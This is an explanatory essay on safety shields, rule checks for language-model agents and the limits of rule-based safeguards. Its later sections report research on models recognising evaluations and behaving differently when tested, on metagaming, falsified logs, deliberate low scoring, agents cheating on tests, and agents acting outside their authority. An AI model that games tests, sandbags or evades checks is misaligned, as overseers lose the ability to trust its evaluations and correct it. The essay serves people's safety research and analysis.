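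Step 3 marks cell 5. The first pass of step 4 marks cell 4, because every action on the ice leads to the drop. It leaves cell 3 unmarked, because the robot can still step left to cell 2. The second pass adds nothing, so the marked set is {4, 5}.

| Cell | A step right could lead to | A step left leads to | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 or 2 | 0 | Both |
| 1 | 2 or 3 | 0 | Both |
| 2 | 3 or 4 | 1 | Left only |
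| 3 | 4 or 5 | 2 | Left only |

The shield must therefore forbid stepping right at cells 2 and 3. A simpler rule that forbids only moves that could end directly in the drop would still allow a step right at cell 2. If that step covered two cells, the robot would land on the ice, and no later rule could keep it out of the drop.

The calculation assumes the worst possible length for each step, so the rule holds however unlucky the robot is. The model can be coarse, but it must include everything that could happen. For example, if a step right sometimes covered three cells, the robot could reach the ice from cell 1, where the table allows both moves.

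Alshiekh and colleagues prove that a shield built this way never allows a violation, as long as the environment behaves as the model permits. They also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible, forbidding an action only when, in some environment consistent with the model, that action would create a risk that no later choice could remove.

A specification can also depend on the past. In one of their examples, the valve on a 100-litre water tank has to keep each setting for at least three seconds, so the model's state has to include how recently the valve changed as well as the water level. The tank must neither overflow nor run dry. Water flows in at 1 to 2 litres per second while the valve is open, and out at 0 to 1 litre per second. The resulting shield doesn't allow the valve to open when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow at the highest rate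 with no outflow would take it from 94 litres to 100.

### The first experiments with shields

Alshiekh and colleagues trained agents with and without shields in four kinds of environment. Each shield for which they report a computing time took two seconds or less to build.

In two small grid worlds, a robot had to visit coloured areas in a fixed order without hitting a wall. One grid also had bombs, where the robot could stay for at most two steps in a row, and the other had a moving opponent. Only agents without a shield earned negative rewards. The shielded agents also tended to learn faster, partly because they could learn from several actions at once when the shield rejected some. In the grid with the opponent, the only agent to find the best route ranked three actions and received no penalties for rejected ones.

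In a driving simulation, a car had to circle a block without hitting a wall. The shield used only information about which walls were within 60 pixels. The car with the shield never crashed and learned faster than the car without one, which was still crashing at the end of training.

In the Atari game *Seaquest*, the agent controlled a submarine. The rules required it to surface before its oxygen ran out, and forbade surfacing while it had enough oxygen but no rescued divers on board. The shield prevented all violations and left the score about the same. With the water tank, agents reached the best policy with or without a shield, but the shielded agents reached it much sooner.

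These results come from simulations in which the shield received accurate information. In *Seaquest*, the agent received only the screen image, but the shield read the depth, the oxygen level and the number of divers directly from the simulator. A shield in the real world may have to rely on a learned perception system for such facts, and that system can be wrong.

### Allowing a limited risk

A shield of this kind ignores probabilities. If a step right in the corridor covered two cells only once in 1,000 times, the shield would still forbid that step at cell 2, even if the designers would accept the risk for a reward at cell 3.

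Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, replace the absolute ban with a limit p on the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state. They first calculate the smallest possible risk β in each state. It is 1 in an unsafe state, and in any other state

β(state) = the smallest value, over all actions, of the sum of P(next state) × β(next state)

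In the corridor, β is 1 on the ice and 0 in cells 0 to 3, where the robot can always turn back. The agent then starts each episode with a risk budget of p. Whenever it acts, it assigns a new budget to each state that could follow, subject to two conditions:

- The average of the new budgets, weighted by the probability of each state, must not exceed the current budget.
- No state may get a budget below its own β.

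With p at 1%, the robot can step right at cell 2. It has to assign a budget of 1 to the ice, which uses about 0.1 percentage points, and it carries the remaining 0.9% to cell 3. By going back and repeating the step, it can take it ten times in total. The budget left is then too small for an eleventh, except as an occasional random choice. Stepping right at cell 3 always leads to the ice or the drop, so a budget of 1% is never enough to choose it outright.

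An unsafe state requires a budget of 1, and the average budget never rises above its initial value, so the probability of reaching an unsafe state in an episode is at most p. This bound holds during and after training, whatever the policy has learned. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also prove that the best policy under this shield earns almost as much reward as the best policy that keeps the risk within p. The difference shrinks as the estimates of β become more accurate, as long as some policy keeps the risk below p by some margin.

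The method requires the true probabilities of everything relevant to safety, and a list of possible outcomes is not enough. The estimates of β also have to be upper bounds, because an underestimate would let the agent take more risk than the limit allows. The guarantee applies to each episode separately, so with a limit of 5%, an agent may fail in up to one episode in 20 on average.

The team tested the method in six simulated environments, with safety limits between 0.1% and 5%. The shielded agents stayed within the limit throughout. In the two environments with a bridge over lava, an unshielded agent quickly settled on the direct but risky route, while the shielded agent took much longer to find a safe one. The shielded agents eventually earned close to the maximum reward in four of the environments. Two common methods of constrained optimisation also seemed to learn the safety limit but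 did significantly worse overall. The largest test, a version of *Pac-Man*, still had more than 100,000 states after the team removed the coins from the safety model, because coins affect the score but not whether a ghost catches the player.

### Uncertainty about the current state

The corridor shield also assumes that the robot knows which cell it is in. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) describes a shield for agents with incomplete information. It tracks every state the agent could be in, given its observations and actions so far, and allows an action only if it is safe in all of them. If the robot could be in cell 1 or cell 2, for example, the shield forbids a step right. After a step left, the robot must be in cell 0 or cell 1, and the shield allows both directions again. The designers need to know which outcomes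 are possible but not how likely they are.

The team tested these shields in six small grid worlds, in which agents had to avoid traps, patrols or an empty battery. The table gives the average number of episodes with a violation for one learning algorithm, REINFORCE, in an experiment with 5,000 training episodes. In two of the settings, the team removed the shield after the first 1,000 episodes, either all at once or gradually, by applying it with a probability that fell from 1 to 0.

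| Setting | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Sudden removal | 1,867 | 502 |
| Gradual removal | 27 | 5 |

An agent that trains behind a shield never experiences the consequences of forbidden actions, so it has little reason to avoid them once they become available. When the shield was removed suddenly, agents broke the rules in nearly half of the remaining 4,000 episodes, compared with 63% of episodes for agents trained without a shield. When the shield was removed gradually, agents occasionally received a penalty for an unsafe action while the shield still blocked most others, and they learned to avoid almost all unsafe actions.

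Gradually removing the shield did not eliminate violations, though. Carr and colleagues suggest this approach for shields that are stricter than necessary, where a violation would be unfortunate but not dangerous. The result also comes from very small environments and doesn't show how an agent would behave in states left out of training.

Keeping agents alive often made learning faster. In a maze of traps, an agent that moved at random crashed after about 12 steps, while a shielded one reached the exit after about 47. But a shield doesn't steer the agent towards its goal. In another environment, where the agent had to escape from a faster robot, an agent moving at random succeeded about 1% of the time without a shield and only 8% with one.

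### Shields without a reliable model

For many tasks, nobody can write down every possible outcome of every action. Goodall and Belardinelli therefore use a learned world model, a network that predicts what the agent will observe next. Before each action, the system simulates several possible futures. If too many of them break the rules, a backup policy trained only to avoid violations takes over.

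The number of simulated futures determines how accurate the estimated risk is. For an error of at most ε with probability 1 − δ, the system needs

m ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

simulations if the model is perfect. To be within five percentage points with 95% confidence, it needs 738. With a learned model the requirement is four times as high, and the guarantee holds only if the model's predictions are close enough to reality. Goodall and Belardinelli admit that this may require the agent to have explored the whole environment first.

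They tested the system on simulated vehicles that had to reach a target while avoiding hazards, and compared it with constrained optimisation that used the same kind of world model. The table gives averages over five runs.

| Task | Learned shield: violations / reward | Constrained optimisation: violations / reward |
|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 9,354 / 17.32 | 24,996 / 19.15 |
| PointGoal2 | 29,720 / 10.64 | 52,157 / 15.78 |
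| CarGoal1 | 11,423 / 8.87 | 28,639 / 11.23 |

The learned shield reduced violations by 43% to 63%, but thousands still occurred. It also earned less reward on average, although the difference on CarGoal1 was small compared with the variation between runs. Part of the problem is that a policy trained only for reward may keep steering towards a hazard while the backup policy keeps braking, so the vehicle never takes the safe way round. The tested versions therefore also penalised the main policy for unsafe behaviour.

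Designers can also build the shield from past mistakes. Shperberg and colleagues store every catastrophic combination of state and action in a table, and forbid all their agents from repeating it. The agents still have to make each mistake once, and the method assumes that they then learn which action was responsible, perhaps from a simulator or from experts who investigate accidents. If the robot in the corridor falls from cell 5, for example, the mistake may have been the earlier step right at cell 2.

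### Rules for language-model agents

A language model can act on the world by calling tools, such as a function that cancels a flight or edits a file. Developers can leave a tool off the model's list, which works like an action mask. They can also limit permissions, as Zhong and colleagues did when they made the tests for coding agents read-only. A program outside the model can also check each call before it runs. It usually blocks a forbidden call instead of replacing it, and the agent can try something else.

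The simplest approach is to write the rules into the model's instructions, but this doesn't enforce them. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) tested agents on office-style tasks with organisational rules added to the instructions. People reviewed all 600 runs. Adding the rules sometimes reduced violations but didn't eliminate them. One difficulty was that the agents lacked facts they needed to apply the rules. For instance, a ban on sending customer records outside the company doesn't help if nothing indicates that a recipient works elsewhere. A separate check can look up such facts before a tool call goes through.

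*NOMOS* (2026) translates a written policy into checks of this kind. The checks were tested on simulated customer service for an airline and a shop, where agents had to follow rules such as those on cancellations. A separate, hand-written program then measured violations in the recorded conversations as a share of all calls that changed a booking or an order.

| | Airline | Shop |
|---|---|---|
| Rules covered by the count | 16 | 11 |
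| Reduction in the violation rate | 26-fold | 4.5-fold |
| Reduction if one confirmation can cover several actions | 14-fold | 2.6-fold |
| Calls refused | 226 | 208 |
| Share refused for lack of the customer's confirmation | 61% | 84% |

A 4.5-fold reduction leaves 22% of the original violation rate, so the checks were far from complete for the shop. The third row of the table shows that the measured benefit also changed considerably with the interpretation of an ambiguous rule. The policy required the customer's confirmation, but this could mean before every action or once for a group of actions, and a program can implement only one reading.

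Checks can also make an agent less useful if they refuse a call that the task requires, or if the agent can't find another way to do the task after a refusal. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) measured this on 50 airline tasks and 114 shop tasks, with four attempts at each. Its system, FORGE, expresses the rules in Datalog, a logic programming language. In the runs where FORGE refused at least one call, agents followed the rules better and completed about as many tasks as they did without FORGE. The checks changed the average running time by less than 7% and the cost of using the models by less than 4%.

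*Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports that checks can even raise task success. Its benchmark grades an agent by the final state of the database, but the tools carry out forbidden calls, so an agent that wrongly cancels a booking may fail the task without receiving any sign of the error. If a check refuses the cancellation, the agent still has a chance to take the correct action.

These benchmarks favour checks because following the company's policy is part of the task, so a forbidden call would often have led to failure anyway. Restrictions can reduce task success more when they remove something the agent needs, as hiding the tests did for Zhong and colleagues' coding agents.

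Unlike the corridor shield, the checks do not account for later steps. A requirement such as "the customer has confirmed" concerns one call, so the program can verify it without predicting what will happen next. To rule out every call that might make a later violation unavoidable, the developers would need a model of everything that could follow. They can build one for a valve or a small grid, but hardly for an agent that sends emails, because they would have to list every way the recipients might respond.

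## Why keeping the rules is not doing what was intended

A mask or shield removes some of a policy's options but doesn't change how the policy chooses among the rest. For example, a policy that was four times as likely to stand still as to step left keeps that ratio after an action mask removes the step right. A policy that learned the wrong cue therefore keeps using it to choose among the actions the rules allow.

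### A safe robot in the wrong place

In the corridor with the drop in cell 5 and ice in cell 4, the shield forbids stepping right from cells 2 and 3. Suppose the robot's job is to fetch an object, and it can also stand still, which is safe everywhere except on the ice. In training, the object was always somewhere to the robot's right, and the robot learned to go right whenever it can and to stand still otherwise.

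In use, the robot starts in cell 1 and the object lies in cell 0. The robot takes a long step right to cell 3, where the shield forbids another, so it stays there. The shield would have allowed the robot to move three steps to the left and reach the object. The robot has broken no rule, but it never fetches the object.

The designers could add a rule that the robot must reach the object. That is easy in a corridor, where a short program could work out the route without a learned policy. Designers usually turn to training because they can't write down what success looks like, as when the task is to spot pneumonia on an X-ray. Their rules tend to cover what is easy to state, such as "never enter cell 5", and leave the rest to the learned policy. A rule can correct a wrong choice if the only action it permits happens to be the right one, but this becomes less likely as the number of permitted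 actions grows.

### Rules that depend on a detector

The corridor shield uses the robot's true position, but a warehouse robot with the rule "stop if a person is detected" depends on a learned detector. Its designers can prove that the robot stops whenever the detector reports a person, but not that the detector reports every person.

Suppose 98% of the people in the detector's test images wear high-visibility vests. The detector finds 99% of the people with a vest and 60% of those without, so it finds 98.2% overall. If visitors walk through the warehouse without vests, the detector misses 40% of them. The robot still follows its rule every time, because the rule only applies when the detector reports somebody.

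*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* cites a study in which an older type of classifier recognised horses by a copyright watermark, and a neural network may have recognised aeroplanes by the sky behind them. If a rule that kept vehicles clear of aeroplanes used such a network to detect them, it would be unreliable inside a hangar, where there is no sky behind them.

One defence of such rules is that a detector is easier to check than a whole policy. It has one task, people can label the right answers, and designers can randomise clothing and backgrounds in its training images. They can also reverse the rule, so that the robot moves only if the detector confirms that the path is clear. The robot is then more likely to stop than to proceed in an unfamiliar scene. A laser scanner that stops the robot for any solid object needs no learned cue, although the robot will also stop for cardboard boxes.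 This defence works well for physical facts but is weaker for a rule such as "do not send confidential information", because no simple sensor measures confidentiality.

### Blocking one route

When a rule blocks the action that a policy would otherwise take, the policy may instead take a very similar action that the rule doesn't cover. The standard source for this argument is *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on Arbital, a website that explained problems in AI alignment.

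Its main example is an imaginary AI system whose goal is to make people happy. At first the system tells jokes and takes out the rubbish. As it becomes more capable, it discovers that heroin would produce more happiness, so the programmers add a penalty for giving people heroin. The system moves on to cocaine, then to a new, unlisted drug, then to paying humans to give people heroin, and then to advertising that persuades people to take it. After each correction, the system behaves acceptably until it discovers new options.

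*Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* explains why a system banned from one behaviour tends to replace it with a similar one. The system probably chose the banned behaviour because it scored highly on the system's goal, and close variants are likely to score highly too.

Even thorough rules can leave a gap. Suppose 200 routes lead to the same harmful result, and the rules have an independent 99% chance of blocking each one. The chance that at least one route remains open is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. A policy that acted at random would rarely take an open route, but one that searches for a high score may well find it.

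Arbital's argument has three preconditions:

- The system chooses actions by their consequences, or searches in some other way that can arrive at a similar action when one is blocked.
- There are too many possible actions for the designers to be sure that they have described all the relevant ones.
- The designers can't give the system an exact definition of what they value.

Noughts and crosses doesn't meet the second condition, because a person can check all nine squares to see that no other square works just like the centre. The corridor is also small enough to check completely. Chess doesn't meet the third condition, because a program can have an exact definition of winning. Sending emails on a company's behalf meets the second and third conditions, and a capable agent may well meet the first.

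Read-only tests did not stop all of Zhong and colleagues' coding agents from cheating, but the tests worked well against Claude Opus 4.1. Blocking a trained policy's usual way of cheating can be enough, because the policy doesn't necessarily try every alternative. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), OpenAI's audits also found agents that had acted outside their authority during tasks.

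One commenter on the Arbital article accepts the argument but doubts that anyone would build the system it describes. The commenter thinks that maximising a written goal and adding penalties for bad solutions is so clearly unworkable that sensible developers will choose other designs. Someone replies that advanced agents will probably end up maximising something over a large range of options, whatever their designers call it. Reinforcement learning partly supports each side. The finished policy may contain no explicit search, but training favours whatever behaviour earns the most reward.

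Arbital recommends listing what a system may do instead of what it may not. An agent that can use only three approved tools has far fewer ways around the rules, though it is also less useful. The list doesn't control how the agent uses those tools, so an agent with a wrong goal can still pursue it within the rules.

### Errors that a block hides

A shield can make two very different policies look equally safe. Suppose two robots each take 1,000 steps. The shield replaces 2 unsafe steps chosen by the first robot and 400 chosen by the second, so both finish with no violations. If a fault disables the shield 1% of the times it is needed, the first robot will average 0.02 violations and the second will average 4.

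A policy trained behind a shield may never have learned to avoid hazards itself, as Carr and colleagues found when they suddenly removed their shields. Its good record then depends on the shield, and a designer can't tell this by counting violations alone.

The remedy is to count the blocked actions as well, so that designers learn about dangerous errors without the accidents. They can record each replacement a replacing shield makes, or how much probability a mask removes. These records can even reveal a wrong goal. In the corridor, the robot in cell 3 would repeatedly try to step right, and a designer who noticed this could ask why it wasn't going to the object.

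However, the records cover only errors that would break a rule. If the corridor ended in a wall after cell 3, the shield would have nothing dangerous to block, so its log would be empty even though the robot would still wait at the wrong end.

### Being tested as a cue

To randomise a feature, designers need to produce more than one version of it. For example, they can paste a picture of a bird onto a background of land or water, or put a coin anywhere in a game level. But they can't train an agent on unchecked episodes, because the reward comes from a check. A policy that behaves well only when checked therefore earns the same reward in training as one that always behaves well. Designers can make an episode look unchecked, but this works only as long as the model can't tell the difference.

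OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, examined this problem in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) describes one of that paper's experiments in more detail. The experiment tracked part of the reinforcement learning that produced OpenAI's model o3, a stage meant to improve the model's abilities before any safety training.

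The researchers gave successive versions of the model alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its makers intend and were not part of its training. The share of responses in which the model's written reasoning identified the situation as an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%. On tests of engineering ability the share stayed at zero, so the model had not just started to mention alignment tests everywhere.

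Schoen and Nitishinskaya suggest that a broader habit was developing, which they call metagaming. It means reasoning about rewards, grading or oversight that are not part of the task as described. Such reasoning helps earn reward in many kinds of task, so training could favour it without anybody intending this. The share of responses with metagaming rose on both alignment and ability tests, even where the reasoning stayed about the same length.

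Later training, including safety training, had very different effects on different tests. The table compares the model at the end of ability training with the released model.

| Test | Metagaming, before / after | Misaligned actions, before / after |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifying a log | 54.9% / 2.7% | 95.2% / 0.7% |
| Deliberately scoring low | 23.5% / 54.5% | 1.7% / 10.8% |
| Impossible coding task | 62.1% / 58.3% | not given |

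The apparent success in the first row has two possible explanations. The model may have learned to keep honest logs for the right reasons, or it may have learned to stop writing about the grader. Schoen and Nitishinskaya were still working on how to tell these apart. They also warn that training directly against reasoning about the grader could make it harder to detect instead of removing it.

Many models appear able to recognise a test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to judge which of 746 transcripts came from tests (413) and which from real use (333). Their AUC, the measure used earlier for the pneumonia network, ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of three large companies did better than that company's older ones. The scores also partly reflected a wrong cue, namely which model had written the transcript. This accounted for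 11.25% of the variation in scores in a separate check on transcripts from real use, so the team added a partial correction.

A model's responses don't always show what it has recognised. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) examined the internal activity of six models with public parameters. In every model, a simple calculation on the activity of the best layer separated test questions from ordinary conversations with an AUC above 0.7. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's responses to test questions showed no sign that it had recognised a test. Test questions also differ from conversations in style and subject, which may account for some of the separation. In the two models the team could follow through training, the distinction was present before fine-tuning.

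Outside evaluators have had to take this into account. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* records that the organisation declined to give a formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Heidari and colleagues mention what appears to be the same case, in which the evaluator considered its tests unreliable because the model so often recognised them as tests. In May, Apollo reported that Meta's Muse Spark had the highest rate of evaluation awareness it had observed. The stated rate doesn't rise with every new model, though. Forkast reports that it was 16% for GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5.

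A model can recognise a test without behaving differently in it. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites earlier work in which only five of 25 models showed a gap in compliance of more than 1% between situations that seemed observed and unobserved. When models do behave differently, they may behave worse in the test. Hsu and Arnesen's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (2026) compared six OpenAI models in safety tests and in similar situations from real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Infobae reports gaps of 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points on a test of whether agents respect warnings.

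The models' guesses about the test's purpose seem to explain much of this. A model succeeded 61.3% of the time when it correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when it inferred that the test was about resisting malicious instructions. Hsu and Arnesen also varied what they told the models. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but naming the right or wrong purpose changed the results substantially, in opposite directions. The comparison with real use is approximate because no test matches a real situation exactly.

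*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a more worrying result from an informal experiment, which added one sentence telling the model that its environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. With that sentence, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut 7% of the time, down from 34%. The rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work very tentative, and the comparison used a single environment. The added sentence also gives a clue about what the test measures, so the result is compatible with Hsu and Arnesen's.

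Developers can respond by observing models in real use and building tests from real conversations. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) combines fixed tests with monitoring during training and deployment and with audits that search for failures. But monitoring real use finds some errors only after they have happened. Models can also recognise simulations based on real conversations, for example from inconsistent responses by simulated tools. Infobae reports OpenAI's finding that an environment that seems realistic to one generation of models may be recognisably artificial to the next. Hiding the difference between a test and real use becomes harder as models improve, unlike randomising the background of a bird picture for a classifier.

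### Biased data and wrong objectives

Evaluation awareness also bears on Branwen's claim that wrong objectives are more dangerous than biased data. He argues in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* that biased data tend to be a self-limiting problem, because a model's mistakes in use provide new examples of the kind its training data lacked. A wrong objective, by contrast, does more damage as the algorithm gets better at pursuing it, and no amount of representative data will correct it. Branwen also thinks wrong objectives are more common, because people consider where their data come from but rarely how much harm different mistakes will do.

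He has some evidence that biased data seldom make a model useless. In one study, the accuracy of a program that recognised cars fell from 57% to 36% on pictures from a different collection, and none of the programs tested fell close to zero. His examples of wrong objectives are more complete failures. A simulated bicycle was rewarded for moving towards a target but not penalised for moving away, so it learned to circle the target. A football robot rewarded for touching the ball learned to vibrate against it.

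The opposing view is that both problems are failures to specify the intended cue. When a CoinRun agent runs past the coin, its behaviour alone may not show whether the coin never moved in training or the reward was wrong. Branwen himself gives the real example of Google Photos, which labelled pictures of Black people as gorillas in 2015. The training data may have contained too few of their faces, or the loss function may have treated this mistake as no worse than any other. Either way, people knew something about the task that the training did not include.

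The distinction still matters for the repair, because moving the coin helps only if the reward is correct. Branwen is right that better data can't fix a wrong reward. His argument that the damage from biased data is self-limiting is weaker, because it requires somebody to notice the mistakes and add the right answers to the training data. A hospital that never checks a model's diagnoses will collect no corrections. If a policy misbehaves only when it isn't being checked, its mistakes won't enter the training data.

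Branwen worries more about systems that do the wrong thing well than about systems that do the right thing badly. Goal misgeneralisation is a problem of the first kind, even though its cause lies in the data. His ranking is therefore more convincing for a classifier whose errors people routinely see and correct than for a capable agent that works without supervision.

### When failure rates multiply

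Both safeguards are still worth using despite these limits. Randomised training makes a policy less likely to learn the wrong cue, and rules limit the damage if it does. Developers of large models already combine several measures. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes a "defense in depth" that consists of alignment, isolated test environments, safeguards that block certain outputs or actions, and monitoring.

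Layering seems to offer very low failure rates. If two safeguards each fail once in 100 cases, it is tempting to conclude that both fail together only once in 10,000. The general formula is

P(both fail) = P(first fails) × P(second fails, given that the first has failed)

The probability that both safeguards fail equals the product of their overall failure rates only if the failures are independent, meaning the second safeguard is equally likely to fail whether or not the first does.

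Suppose the warehouse robot's policy should steer it around people, and a rule stops the robot if a camera-based detector reports a person. In good light, the policy and the detector each fail in 1% of encounters. In dim light, which accounts for 5% of encounters, each fails half the time. Each therefore fails in 0.05 × 50% + 0.95 × 1% = 3.45% of encounters overall. Even if their failures are independent within each kind of light, dim light makes them more likely to fail together. The table also includes a second detector with the same weakness.

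| Safeguards | All fail, if failures were independent | All fail, with the shared weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Policy only | 3.45% | 3.45% |
| Policy and one detector | 0.12% | 1.26% |
| Policy and two detectors | 0.004% | 0.63% |

Multiplying the separate failure rates understates the risk by a factor of about ten with one detector and about 150 with two. The first detector fails 37% of the time when the policy has failed, compared with 3.45% overall. Adding a second detector of the same kind only halves the remaining risk, because nearly all of the joint failures happen in dim light.

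A laser scanner with the same overall failure rate of 3.45% would be much more useful if it worked equally well in any light, because the joint failure rate with the policy would fall to 0.12%. It therefore makes sense to choose safeguards that fail for different reasons, even if neither is the most accurate available. A policy and a detector trained on the same recordings may share a shortcut, such as the vests. A shield built by hand from the building's layout doesn't have that shortcut, although its designers may have made other mistakes.

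Designers can measure the dependence by collecting cases where the policy failed and counting how often the rule fails in them. This takes many trials, because 10,000 encounters in the example would produce only about 345 policy failures. If the model behaves differently when it recognises a test, the measured rates for several safeguards could also be wrong at once.

The calculation applies only to harms that both safeguards cover. The corridor shield prevents falls but was not designed to send the robot to the object. When the robot has learned to go right and the object is on its left, the shield fails to correct it 100% of the time, so the two safeguards together let this error through as often as the training alone does.
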